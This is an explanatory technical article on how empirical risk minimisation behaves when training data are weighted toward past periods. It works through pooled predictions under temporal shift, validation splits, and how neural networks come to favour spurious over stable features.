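# Empirical risk minimisation under distribution shift: how training data weighted toward the past shapes what a model learns

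## What are empirical risk minimisation, learned features and distribution shift?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way of fitting a machine-learning model. It selects, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. Those examples nearly always come from the past, while the model is used on cases that arise later. A difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is called a distribution shift.

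School portraits are a convenient example. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015), in *A Century of Portraits*, collected 37,921 front-facing photographs of American high-school seniors from yearbooks of 1905 to 2013. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) used the collection for a prediction task in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for testing models on data later than their training data. A classifier predicts from a small grey image whether the student is male or female. It trains on portraits from 1930 up to 1970 and is tested on later ones. Girls' hairstyles changed from finger waves in the 1930s to "winged" flips in the 1960s and long straight hair in the 2000s. Smiles grew broader over most of the century, while the suit remained the default dress for boys. A classifier can learn any of the regularities in the early portraits, but nothing in those portraits indicates which will last.

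### Empirical risk and population risk

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes learning as follows. Inputs x arrive independently from a distribution P(x), and each receives an answer y according to a second distribution, P(y|x). Both are unknown, and both stay fixed. A loss L(y, f(x)) measures how far the prediction of a model f lies from the answer; for a classifier the simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity to keep small is the population risk, the expected loss over everything the distribution can produce:

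R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))] = ∫ L(y, f(x)) dP(x, y)

Nobody can compute this, since P is unknown. ERM puts the empirical risk in its place, the average loss over the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

With the 0-or-1 loss, R is the probability of a mistake and R̂ is the fraction of training portraits the model gets wrong. As Vapnik points out, least squares and maximum likelihood are both cases of ERM, so ERM applies well beyond classifiers. For example, training a language model to predict the next word by maximising the likelihood of its training text also minimises an empirical risk.

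For a single model fixed in advance, averaging over enough independent examples brings R̂ close to R. But ERM picks a model because its R̂ is low, and in a large enough set of candidates some will have a low R̂ by chance. Vapnik's condition therefore requires R̂ to approach R across the whole set of candidates at once. His bounds on the gap between R̂ and R tighten as the number of examples grows relative to the capacity of the set, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. When there are few examples relative to that capacity, even zero training error doesn't guarantee a low R.

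All of this concerns risk under the distribution that produced the training examples. Write R_train for that risk and R_deploy for the risk under the deployment distribution, the data the model meets in use. Then, for any model f,

R_deploy(f) = R̂(f) + (R_train(f) − R̂(f)) + (R_deploy(f) − R_train(f))

Vapnik's theory bounds the first difference, which shrinks with more examples from the same source. The second difference is zero when the two distributions are the same but can be large when they differ, and for a given model, more training data does not reduce it.

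*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting competition run by NIST, the American standards institute, in which Census workers had written the training digits and high-school students wrote the official test digits. Systems with under 1% error on held-out Census digits did substantially worse on the students' handwriting. Yann LeCun later spread both groups of writers across training and test sets to make MNIST, which became a standard benchmark. This worked because samples from both groups already existed, but a developer whose test data lie in the future cannot mix them into the training set.

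### Features, the representation and the last layer

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and can use to predict. In a linear model somebody chooses the features beforehand. For the portraits they might be hair length, the curvature of the lips and the presence of a suit, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements:

f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

Training determines only the coefficients β. A feature with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the prediction, however informative it might have been.

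A neural network starts from pixels and has to build its own features. Most of its layers together compute a function g(x), a list of numbers called the representation, and the last layer combines those numbers:

f(x) = v · g(x) + b

Here v holds the last layer's weights and b is a constant. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, distinguishes a network's weights, which stay fixed after training, from its activations, the numbers it produces for a given input. The representation of a portrait consists of activations. Training adjusts g and v together, so the same average loss shapes both which features the network learns and how heavily it weights each one.

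A network can therefore fail on later portraits for two reasons. Its representation may lack the feature that would have worked, or the feature may be present but given little weight by the last layer. The second fault is much easier to repair because only one layer needs retraining, as *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) stresses. This fault is not rare. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found useful features inside ERM networks whose predictions relied on something else. Researchers can study the representation separately by freezing g and fitting only a new last layer. In *Drift Happens*, a comparison of network types on dated data, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) did this for the portraits with nine image networks that other researchers had trained on large, general collections of pictures.

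A stable feature predicts the answer equally well in old and new data. A spurious feature predicts it in most of the training data but fails in deployment. For example, a network might learn to identify girls by the curled hair common in the 1940s, which would fail on the straight hair of 2005. Both definitions involve two sets of data, so the training set alone cannot show whether a feature is stable or spurious.

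### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and answers Y can be factored as P(Y|X) P(X) or as P(X|Y) P(Y). Distribution shifts are usually classified by which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

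Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In winter, for example, more of a doctor's patients have influenza, but the disease produces the same symptoms. Suppose 80% of influenza patients and 20% of the others have a fever. If one patient in ten has influenza, a feverish patient has a 31% chance of having it; if half of them do, the chance is 80%. So label shift also changes P(Y|X), and therefore the right prediction for a patient with a fever. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, distinguish covariate shift from label shift by the direction of causation. They use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the inputs determine the answer, and "prior probability shift", their term for label shift, only for problems in which the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms.

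Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). When psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, for example, the same patient with the same symptoms may receive a different label. In a linear model, covariate shift leaves the true coefficients β unchanged, while concept shift replaces them with others (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024, *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*). Concept shift is also harder to notice than covariate shift. If every label flipped while the inputs stayed the same, a developer who saw only the new inputs would have no evidence of the change.

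The portraits contain a milder case. Ginosar and colleagues measured the curve of the lips and found that girls smiled more than boys throughout the century, though both smiled more over time. A slight smile that suggested a girl in 1930 is therefore weaker evidence of a girl in 2000, and may even suggest a boy. This is a concept shift for a model whose only input is the curve of the lips. If the date of each portrait is also an input, the same change can instead count as a covariate shift towards dates absent from the training data.

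Smiles also became more common, so P(X) changed along with P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined shifts were rarer than the pure kinds and impossible to solve. Holzinger and Colletti think combined shifts are more common, which is more plausible for data that span decades. The pure kinds are still worth distinguishing because they affect a fitted model differently.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Many authors use "concept drift" for any of these changes. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022), for instance, applies it to every change in P(X, Y), then calls a change in P(Y|X) "real" and a change in P(X) "virtual". Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition of covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning.

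### Training data as a mixture of periods

A temporal shift is any distribution shift between an earlier and a later period, whichever factor moves. To describe one, Yao and colleagues treat dated data as a mixture. Let Pₜ be the distribution of inputs and answers in period t, and wₜ the share of the training data that comes from that period. The training distribution is then

P_train = Σₜ wₜ Pₜ, with Σₜ wₜ = 1

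Ordinary ERM takes no account of dates. Each example counts once, so a period's share is its number of examples divided by the total, wₜ = nₜ/n, and the empirical risk splits up the same way:

R̂(f) = Σₜ wₜ R̂ₜ(f)

where R̂ₜ is the average loss on the examples from period t. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, treat these shares as one choice among many: a developer may give recent periods more weight than their numbers warrant, or use the latest period alone. The risk they want to minimise is that of the next period, T+1, which has no examples in the training set at all.

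Without such a correction, older data make up a growing share of the training set as data accumulate. Holzinger and Colletti retrain their models at each step on everything collected so far, which they regard as realistic practice. If every year contributes the same amount of data, the newest year makes up half the data after two years and one-fortieth after forty. Language models are in a similar position because they learn from old web scrapes, and Thomas and colleagues note that much of that text is already years old when training begins.

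### Random and time-ordered splits

Developers usually estimate how well a model will do by setting aside a random part of the data before training and testing the model on it afterwards. If all examples come from one distribution, the average loss on the held-out part is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new cases. With dated data, however, a random split gives both parts the same mixture of periods. The test then estimates Σₜ wₜ Rₜ(f), where Rₜ is the population risk in period t. This is the risk on a fresh sample of the same past, but the developer needs to know the risk in period T+1. A time-ordered split comes closer to estimating that risk because it trains on the earlier examples and tests on the later ones.

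Random and time-ordered splits can give very different scores. *SEROA* (2026) tested three models that identify the type of service behind encrypted network traffic. All three scored above 90% on Macro-F1, a measure that gives each class equal weight, when the dataset was split randomly, but their scores fell to roughly 75% when the same dataset was split by time.

Random splits can also mislead when records are closely spaced in time. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models on measurements taken every second aboard a Canadian coast guard ship. Under a random split, nearly every test record has neighbours in the training set from moments before or after, so a model can score well by interpolating between them. Every model's training and test scores were close under this split. When the models were trained on the earliest 80% of records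 and tested on the rest, the two scores diverged sharply for the tree-based models. The ranking of the two model families also reversed, so a developer relying on the random split would have chosen the wrong one.

The size of the error is hard to predict. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, random splitting raised AUC, the chance that a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one, by about 0.014 in one test period but changed it by less than 0.001 in another. For logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, the random split roughly halved the apparent calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual click rates, in both periods. Calibration estimates can therefore be badly off even when AUC barely changes.

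Accuracy on a time-ordered split can also drop because the later examples are harder, so a drop does not by itself show that the distribution has shifted. Yao and colleagues therefore hold out a tenth of the portraits from each training year to measure performance on the old period, and they also train models on data from both periods to check whether the later examples are harder. A single split date still gives only one comparison. Holzinger and Colletti instead fill in a table, which they call a temporal drift matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the performance on period j of a model trained on everything up to period i. Each row shows how performance changes as the test period moves further from the end of the training data.

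## What does a model settle on when most of its training data are old?

When the same input has different labels in different periods of the training data, a model fitted by ERM converges to an average of those labels, weighted according to how many examples of the input each period contributed. This follows from the loss function if the data are unlimited, the model can represent any function of its input, and training reaches the minimum. No real model meets these conditions, but more data of the same kind and better optimisation cannot remove the errors that remain even when they are met.

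### The pooled solution

Take a yes-or-no question, with Y = 1 for "yes". Let ηₜ(x) be the probability of "yes" for input x in period t, and let pₜ(x) be the density of that input in the period, roughly how common it is. The risk on the training mixture is the weighted sum of the periods' risks, so under squared loss a single input x contributes

Σₜ wₜ pₜ(x) Eₜ[(Y − f(x))² | x]

The expectation splits into two terms:

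Eₜ[(Y − f(x))² | x] = (ηₜ(x) − f(x))² + Varₜ(Y | x)

The variance does not depend on f, so only the first term matters for the fit. If f(x) can take any value at each x, setting the derivative to zero gives

f*(x) = Σₜ wₜ pₜ(x) ηₜ(x) / Σₜ wₜ pₜ(x)

Log loss charges −log f(x) when the answer is "yes" and −log(1 − f(x)) when it is "no". Its derivative at x is

Σₜ wₜ pₜ(x) (f(x) − ηₜ(x)) / [f(x)(1 − f(x))]

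which is zero at the same f*. For a single distribution these are old results. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs for both losses, and Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, worked out which other losses share the property. The formula above applies their result to a mixture of periods.

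f*(x) is the average of the periods' correct answers, each weighted by wₜpₜ(x). Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probability that a training example with input x came from that period. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives the same form for the squared loss used to train diffusion models. The optimum for pooled domains is the average of the domains' own optima, each weighted by the probability that the input came from that domain.

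The prediction is therefore correct for the training mixture, and a test on a random split will reveal no problem. If the model predicts 0.83 for some group of held-out examples, 83% of them will be "yes".

The share wₜ is the same for every input, but pₜ(x) varies, so a training set that is 90% old may still contain mostly recent examples of an input that used to be rare. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, studied the same issue in combining existing predictors from several sources. They showed that averaging the predictors in fixed proportions can fail even in very simple problems. Weighting each predictor by its source's density at the input, as Mansour and colleagues proposed in 2008, has guarantees. The strongest guarantees assume that the deployment data are a mixture of the sources, but data from a new period may not be.

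If every input is equally common in all periods, pₜ(x) cancels and the prediction is Σₜ wₜ ηₜ(x). In *MixMin*, Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) used this simpler form to choose training data. They trained a low-compute proxy model on each source, found the weighting of the proxies' outputs that best fitted the target data, and then trained the full model on the sources mixed in those proportions. For a language model with 410 million parameters, the search added less than 0.2% to the compute and improved the loss by 1–5% on four target tasks. The averaged outputs of the proxies could be far less accurate than the retrained model, so the formula helped to set the proportions even though the proxies were far from ideal.

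### A symptom whose meaning has changed

Miller and colleagues illustrate their result with the records of 100 patients who share a symptom, 90 of whom have a certain disease. A model trained with a suitable loss predicts 0.9 for them. Suppose that those records are now old, that the symptom is as common as ever, and that only 20% of the patients who show it today have the disease. If 90% of the training data are old, the pooled prediction is

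0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts "yes" for every patient with the symptom, which is correct for 20% of such patients today. A coin toss would be correct for half of them, and always predicting "no" would be correct for 80%, the highest accuracy possible from the symptom alone.

If a fraction w of the training data is old, the prediction is 0.2 + 0.7w, which passes 0.5 at w = 3/7, or about 43%. The model can therefore favour the old answer even when old data are in the minority, because the old records were more one-sided (0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.2 is).

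Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, describe the label at each input as the result of a vote. A source's vote is its density there multiplied by 2η − 1. In the example the densities are equal, so the old records count 0.8 for "yes" and the new ones 0.6 for "no", and the model settles on "yes" once the old records' share exceeds 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), again 3/7. A high density can make up for a small share. If 2η − 1 has the same size but opposite signs in two sources, the one with only a third of the total weight still decides the label wherever the input is three times as common in it.

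The table compares several training sets, counting only the records of patients with the symptom.

| Training records | Prediction | Correct decisions on current patients | Log loss on current patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 old, 100 new | 0.83 | 20% | 1.45 |
| 9,000 old, 1,000 new | 0.83 | 20% | 1.45 |
| 9,000 old, 100 new | 0.89 | 20% | 1.81 |
| 900 old, 400 new | 0.68 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 100 new only | 0.20 | 80% | 0.50 |

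Ten times more data in the same proportions leaves the prediction at 0.83. The typical sampling error falls from about 0.01 to about 0.003, but the prediction is still 0.63 away from the current answer. Adding only old records moves the prediction towards 0.9.

In the fourth row, the symptom is four times as common among new patients as among old ones. New patients are still a tenth of the training set, but they supply 400 of the 1,300 records with the symptom, which brings the prediction down to about 0.68. The decision is still "yes", so accuracy does not improve, though the log loss does. The decision would change to "no" only if the symptom were more than twelve times as common among new patients as among old ones. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69, which is lower than in any of the first four rows.

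Under ordinary ERM, adding old records makes the estimate of the old answer more precise but also gives that answer more weight. Chen and Feng separate the two effects by averaging the loss over the old and new samples separately, then combining the averages with a chosen weight, so extra old records add precision without adding weight. But the same weight applies to every input. Lowering the weight on old records enough to correct predictions for a symptom whose meaning has changed also reduces the records' influence on symptoms whose meaning has not, where they are still useful.

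Old data can also cause errors before the label flips. At an old share of 40%, the prediction is 0.48, which still gives the right decision. But "yes" and "no" then have almost the same average loss on the training data, while for current patients one is right four times as often as the other. As Chen and Feng point out, a fitted classifier always makes some mistakes, and choosing the wrong label here barely raises the training loss but greatly raises the error rate for current patients.

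An average cannot lie outside the values it averages, so no choice of shares can take the prediction outside the range from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose the probability had instead fallen steadily, from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, and was about to reach 0.3. Training on the newest period alone would still give 0.5. Chen and Feng prove a related limit for support vector machines, a family of classifiers, on problems where the old labels are the reverse of the current ones. Reversing the old labels gives an accurate classifier, but if they are kept as they are and the current sample is at most half the size of the old one, any choice of non-negative weights leaves a worst-case risk exponentially larger than the best achievable.

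### When the input shows its date

The pooled solution averages over periods only where they share an input. If x includes the date, no input occurs in two periods, so each sum in f*(x) has a single term and the prediction for period t is just ηₜ(x). A flexible model would learn 0.9 for the old date and 0.2 for the new one, whatever the proportions of the training data. The estimate for the new date would rest on 100 records instead of 1,000, with a sampling error of about 0.04. Inputs can also reveal their date in part, as a hairstyle does in a school portrait, and the weights then shift towards the periods that the input makes more likely.

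The model must be flexible enough for the date to change how it uses the other inputs. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, tested an extreme case in which the input is a positive or negative number. The label is the number's sign for 20 steps, then the opposite for the next 20, and so on. Because both rules are equally frequent, the pooled answer is a probability of 0.5 for every input. A network fitted to all past data without dates did badly on future steps, while one that also received the time had an error that converged to zero. A linear model with the date as one more term would fail on this task because its coefficient on the number would be the same in every period.

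When the model is in use, it needs the current date, which someone must supply or the model must infer from the input. Given an old date, it will return the old answer. The date can be just a year placed before the text, as Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) did for a language model in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*.

The model must also extrapolate, because it is deployed on dates later than any in its training data. De Silva and colleagues prove that ERM with time as an input approaches the lowest possible future risk, but their theorem assumes that the candidate models include good predictors for the future.

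How the date is encoded affects whether a model extrapolates well. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared encoding time as sines and cosines with encoding it as powers (t, t², t³ and so on). The sines and cosines worked best when two rules alternated, a task on which the powers did poorly. The powers worked best when the rule drifted steadily in one direction. A developer therefore has to guess the form of the change, and past data can support the guess but can't guarantee that the pattern will continue. In the medical example, the probability has changed only once, which gives little to extrapolate from. A decision tree that splits on the raw date doesn't require this guess, because all dates after its last split fall into the same leaf and are treated like the latest training period.

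A network's error rate also depends on where it receives the time as an input. On a task built from small photographs, De Silva and colleagues found that attaching the time to the image instead of to a late layer raised the error rate by almost 0.2.

Records often carry a timestamp, but a network may make little use of it. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that in networks trained on tables of dated records, trends and cycles visible in the raw data faded in the deeper layers. Adding a learnable encoding of the timestamp improved performance. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) counters that the encoding is too small to capture fine-grained changes and that shifts in the inputs and labels often disturb it. A date in the input therefore allows a model to give different answers for different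 periods, but the model does not always learn to do so.

### What depends on the model and its training

The pooled solution is the same for a neural network and a decision forest, and for any optimiser that reaches the minimum, but it depends on the loss. Miller and colleagues give the fourth power of the error as a loss that does not lead to the average. With 90% old data, that loss would give a prediction of about 0.63 for the symptom instead of 0.83. Minimising the number of mistakes would give the majority answer, "yes".

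Architecture matters when the model cannot represent f*. Miller and colleagues show that with squared or log loss, such a model gets as close to f* as it can, measured by the same loss averaged over the training distribution. In their example, six training points lie at three input values, and no straight line passes through the average output at all three. Fitting a line to the six points gives the same result as fitting it to the three averages, each weighted by its number of points. Adjusting the line at one input affects its fit at the others, so a limited model can be wrong even where all periods agree. It is still the best compromise for the given shares of data from each period. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022) notes that a minimiser of the weighted risk is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model in the class has a lower risk on one source without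 a higher risk on another.

Richard and Lippmann tested how close real networks come to the ideal on problems with one input and known probabilities. Three types of network estimated the probabilities closely, but the estimates got worse with less training data or a smaller network. Accuracy also depended on how well the class frequencies in the training data matched the true ones, and those in old data may not match.

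The optimiser affects which features a network learns first and what happens when training continues until the network fits every label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to separate animals from objects in small photographs after relabelling a random 30% of the cats as objects. Since most cats were still labelled "animal", the best prediction for every cat was "animal". A network trained to zero training error classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, reproducing the proportions in the labels instead of following the majority. Other animals were largely unaffected.

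If the same held for the patients, such a network would answer "yes" for about 83% of those with the symptom and "no" for the rest. It would be right in 0.83 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.8, or about 30%, of current cases, while the ideal pooled model would be right in 20%. However, the relabelled cats were chosen at random, and old and new patients may differ in other recorded details. If they do, the network would answer "no" more often for patients who resemble the recent ones.

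## Which features does a neural network learn when the old pattern dominates?

A network trained mostly on old data tends to learn the old pattern first, because using it lowers the average loss fastest. If some training examples break the old pattern, the network often learns the stable feature too, but its last layer may give that feature too little weight. Real networks do not fully reach the pooled solution. When two features fit the training labels equally well, the average loss alone does not determine which one a network uses.

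### The first gradient step

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Take a linear model with two features and labels y = +1 or −1. The stable feature, x_c, always has the same sign as the label. (The subscript stands for "core", the usual name for such a feature in this literature.) The spurious feature, x_s, has a sign s that equals y in a share a of the training examples and −y in the rest. Let b_c and b_s be the strengths of the two features, defined as their squared sizes:

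x_c = √b_c · y and x_s = √b_s · s

The model is f(x) = w_c x_c + w_s x_s, and the log loss for labels of this kind is log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). When both weights are zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to f is −y/2 for every example. A first step of size h therefore gives

w_c = (h/2) √b_c and w_s = (h/2) √b_s (2a − 1)

The factor 2a − 1 is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label minus the share in which it does not. Now take an example on which the two features conflict, so that s = −y. Multiplying the prediction by the label gives

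y f(x) = (h/2) [b_c − b_s(2a − 1)]

The prediction is wrong when b_s(2a − 1) exceeds b_c. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove the same condition for very wide networks early in training, assuming that separate parts of the network process the two features.

With b_c = 1 and b_s = 1.5, the condition becomes 2a − 1 > 2/3, or a > 0.83. At a = 0.8 the bracket is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the model classifies conflicting examples correctly after one step. At a = 0.9 it is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model misclassifies them. If the spurious feature were no stronger than the stable one, no value of a could produce this error.

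Suppose the spurious feature matched the label in every old example. If the pattern has since reversed, a equals the old share of the training data, and the threshold for that share is 83%. If the feature has instead become uninformative, it still matches the label by chance in half of the recent examples, so 2a − 1 equals the old share and the threshold drops to 67%. An uninformative feature can therefore dominate the first step at a lower old share than a reversed one, because the recent data contain fewer counterexamples to it.

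### What continued training changes

In this linear model the early error eventually disappears, as long as some training examples break the old pattern. Once the model fits the majority well, those examples have small gradients, and the conflicting ones account for more of each step. Write u = w_c√b_c and v = w_s√b_s for the contributions of the two features to the prediction. The stable feature is right in every example, so u keeps growing. The spurious contribution v stops growing when the matching and conflicting examples pull on it equally, which for large u happens at

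v = ½ log(a / (1 − a))

For a = 0.9 this is about 1.1. Once u passes v, the model classifies every training example correctly.

How long this takes depends heavily on a. With the strengths above and a step size of 0.1, the model gets conflicting examples wrong for fewer than 30 steps at a = 0.9, but for more than 700 at a = 0.99. At a = 1 the training set has no conflicting examples, so both contributions grow in a fixed ratio of 1.5 to 1, and the model gets wrong any conflicting example it is given later.

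Recovery also requires the stable feature to match the label in every training example. Suppose instead that the stable feature matches the label in 85% of training examples and the spurious feature matches it in 90%, with independent errors. The loss then has a finite minimum, where the stable feature contributes log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and the spurious feature contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the fully trained model follows the spurious feature whenever the two conflict. This is the correct choice for the training mixture, and further training will not change it. The strengths b_c and b_s affect only how quickly the model reaches this minimum.

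### Simplicity bias and slow learning of the minority

Networks with several layers also tend to use simple features before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with images made of two halves, like dominoes. In one version, the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST and the bottom half shows a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Either half is enough to predict the label in training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson repeated the experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their networks relied on the digit alone, and on test images whose halves disagreed, accuracy in the worst group was 0%.

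Fazla and Hashemi observed a similar order of learning on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting birds onto landscapes. About 95% of the training images show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. The network's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

A large majority slows learning of the minority pattern even when the two patterns are equally simple. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the training loss into a majority part and a minority part. They prove that when the minority part is small enough, each minimum of the total loss lies close to a minimum of the majority's loss alone. A step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, except in small regions around the points where the majority's gradient is zero.

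Training can take a long time to move a network's weights even a short distance if the gradients along the way are tiny. In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained an image network on the majority only, then continued on all the data, 3% of which came from the minority. The second stage took 469 epochs (passes through the data) on average, although it changed the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size. In a related comparison, a network with random initial weights needed 140 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on the minority, while one whose weights passed through the majority-only solution during training needed 600. If recent data behave like such a minority, a model first fitted to an old archive and then updated on everything may take longer to learn the recent cases than one trained from scratch.

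They also measured how many more epochs a network needed to reach 90% training accuracy on the minority than on the training set as a whole. When they cut one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to 1% of its normal size, ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, needed about 290% more epochs for that class. The delay was still 113% with the class at 30% of its normal size, and it vanished at 80%. Larger networks generally had shorter delays. The delay was 416% on census records, where high-income women made up 3% of the training set, but only 45% on satellite images with a similar minority share.

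The theory explains part of this. The proven minimum for the catch-up time depends on the curvature of the loss and the precision required, but it does not grow with the imbalance. The evidence that catch-up time grows with the imbalance comes from the experiments, which mostly report training accuracy, and a large network can raise that on 50 images by memorising them. Still, a developer who stops training when the average accuracy levels off may well stop before the network has learned the minority.

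### When more data removes a shortcut and when it adds one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain feature choice by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, one can send a model p first and then correct its errors. Leaving out the unavoidable randomness in the labels, the expected cost for N examples is

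L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. The hypothesis is that a trained network uses roughly the features that minimise this total. With few examples L(p) dominates and a simple model wins. With many, D(p) dominates and the most predictive model wins, however complex. A stable feature that is more complex but more predictive than a shortcut takes over at

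N = (L_stable − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_stable)

The researchers estimate L(p) by training networks on larger and larger parts of a dataset and adding up each network's excess loss on the next examples, until the networks learn the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

The formula also shows why the composition of extra data matters. Suppose that a shortcut is right for every old record and wrong for every recent one, while a stable feature is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. With 900 old records and 100 recent ones, the shortcut requires 0.47 extra bits per record, or 469 in total, which is still fewer than the stable feature's 1,000. If the dataset grows in the same proportions, the stable feature requires fewer extra bits once there are about 2,130 records. If only old records are added, that point comes at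 about 37,700, because each one raises the shortcut's accuracy on the dataset as a whole.

More data can remove a shortcut, but Marty and colleagues also predict a regime in which it does harm. The most predictive model may infer which environment an example comes from and then use associations peculiar to that environment. If that takes a complex model, the network learns it only when the dataset is large enough to justify the complexity, and otherwise relies on the stable feature. The complex model can fail in an environment absent from the training data. Dated records could produce the same effect if a network learned to recognise a period from, say, the quality of its photographs and then applied a rule that held only in that period.

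Experiments on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks tested both predictions. The task was to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. Colour was a simple shortcut, while the watermarks were highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. In the colour experiment, networks moved from colour to digit shape as the training set grew. In the watermark experiment, networks relied most on shape at intermediate training set sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the set grew further. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

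That is close agreement for a theory of this kind, but the setting suits the theory well because the candidate models use separate features and the researchers could freely vary each feature's complexity and reliability. Real networks also shifted gradually between features, whereas the theory predicts an immediate switch. In natural data, where many partly reliable features overlap, the switching point would be hard to calculate in advance.

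### Is the useful feature missing or underweighted?

The 0% accuracy on dominoes with conflicting halves could mean that the representation lacks the stable feature, or only that the last layer gives it little weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues froze each network's representation and trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which the groups were equally common.

They used three kinds of domino, with digits (7 or 9), clothing, or cars and trucks in the bottom half, and varied how often the top half matched the label. For all three kinds, when the top half matched in 95% or 99% of training images, the retrained networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on the bottom half alone. Shah and colleagues had tested only a perfect match, so the two findings are compatible. Exceptions in 1% of training images were enough for the networks to learn the more complex feature.

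The evidence that networks learn features of the bottom half is weaker when the training data contain no exceptions. A new last layer can extract a surprising amount from features learned for something else. In a control experiment, networks trained on the top digits alone, then given a new last layer fitted to the bottom half, reached an accuracy of 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. After training on whole dominoes with a perfect match, retraining the last layer gave clearly higher accuracy for digits, at 99%, but about the same accuracy as the control for clothing and for cars and trucks. There is therefore little sign that the networks in those last two cases learned anything about the bottom half beyond what they would have learned from the top digits alone.

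A test with coloured digits shows the same decline in more steps. Each of five classes had its own colour in most of the training images. The table gives accuracy on the worst group before and after retraining. Ordinary training reached 94.5% when there was no link between colour and class.

| Training images with the class's usual colour | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
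| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Up to 95%, nearly all of the loss comes from the last layer. Above 95%, the representation also gets worse, though it still contains much more information than the original predictions suggest.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on the usual Waterbirds images and another on a version with no birds on mismatched backgrounds. The first reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, and the second 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, both scored about 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Both networks could therefore recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often outweighed the bird in their predictions. In the main benchmark runs, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy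 from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, measured with the training set's own mix of groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background is a useful cue in that mix.

In a reversed version of the task, networks had to identify the background, and the bird acted as the shortcut. When the training data contained no exceptions, worst-group accuracy fell to 36.1%. The original result therefore can't be due simply to backgrounds being easier to learn than birds.

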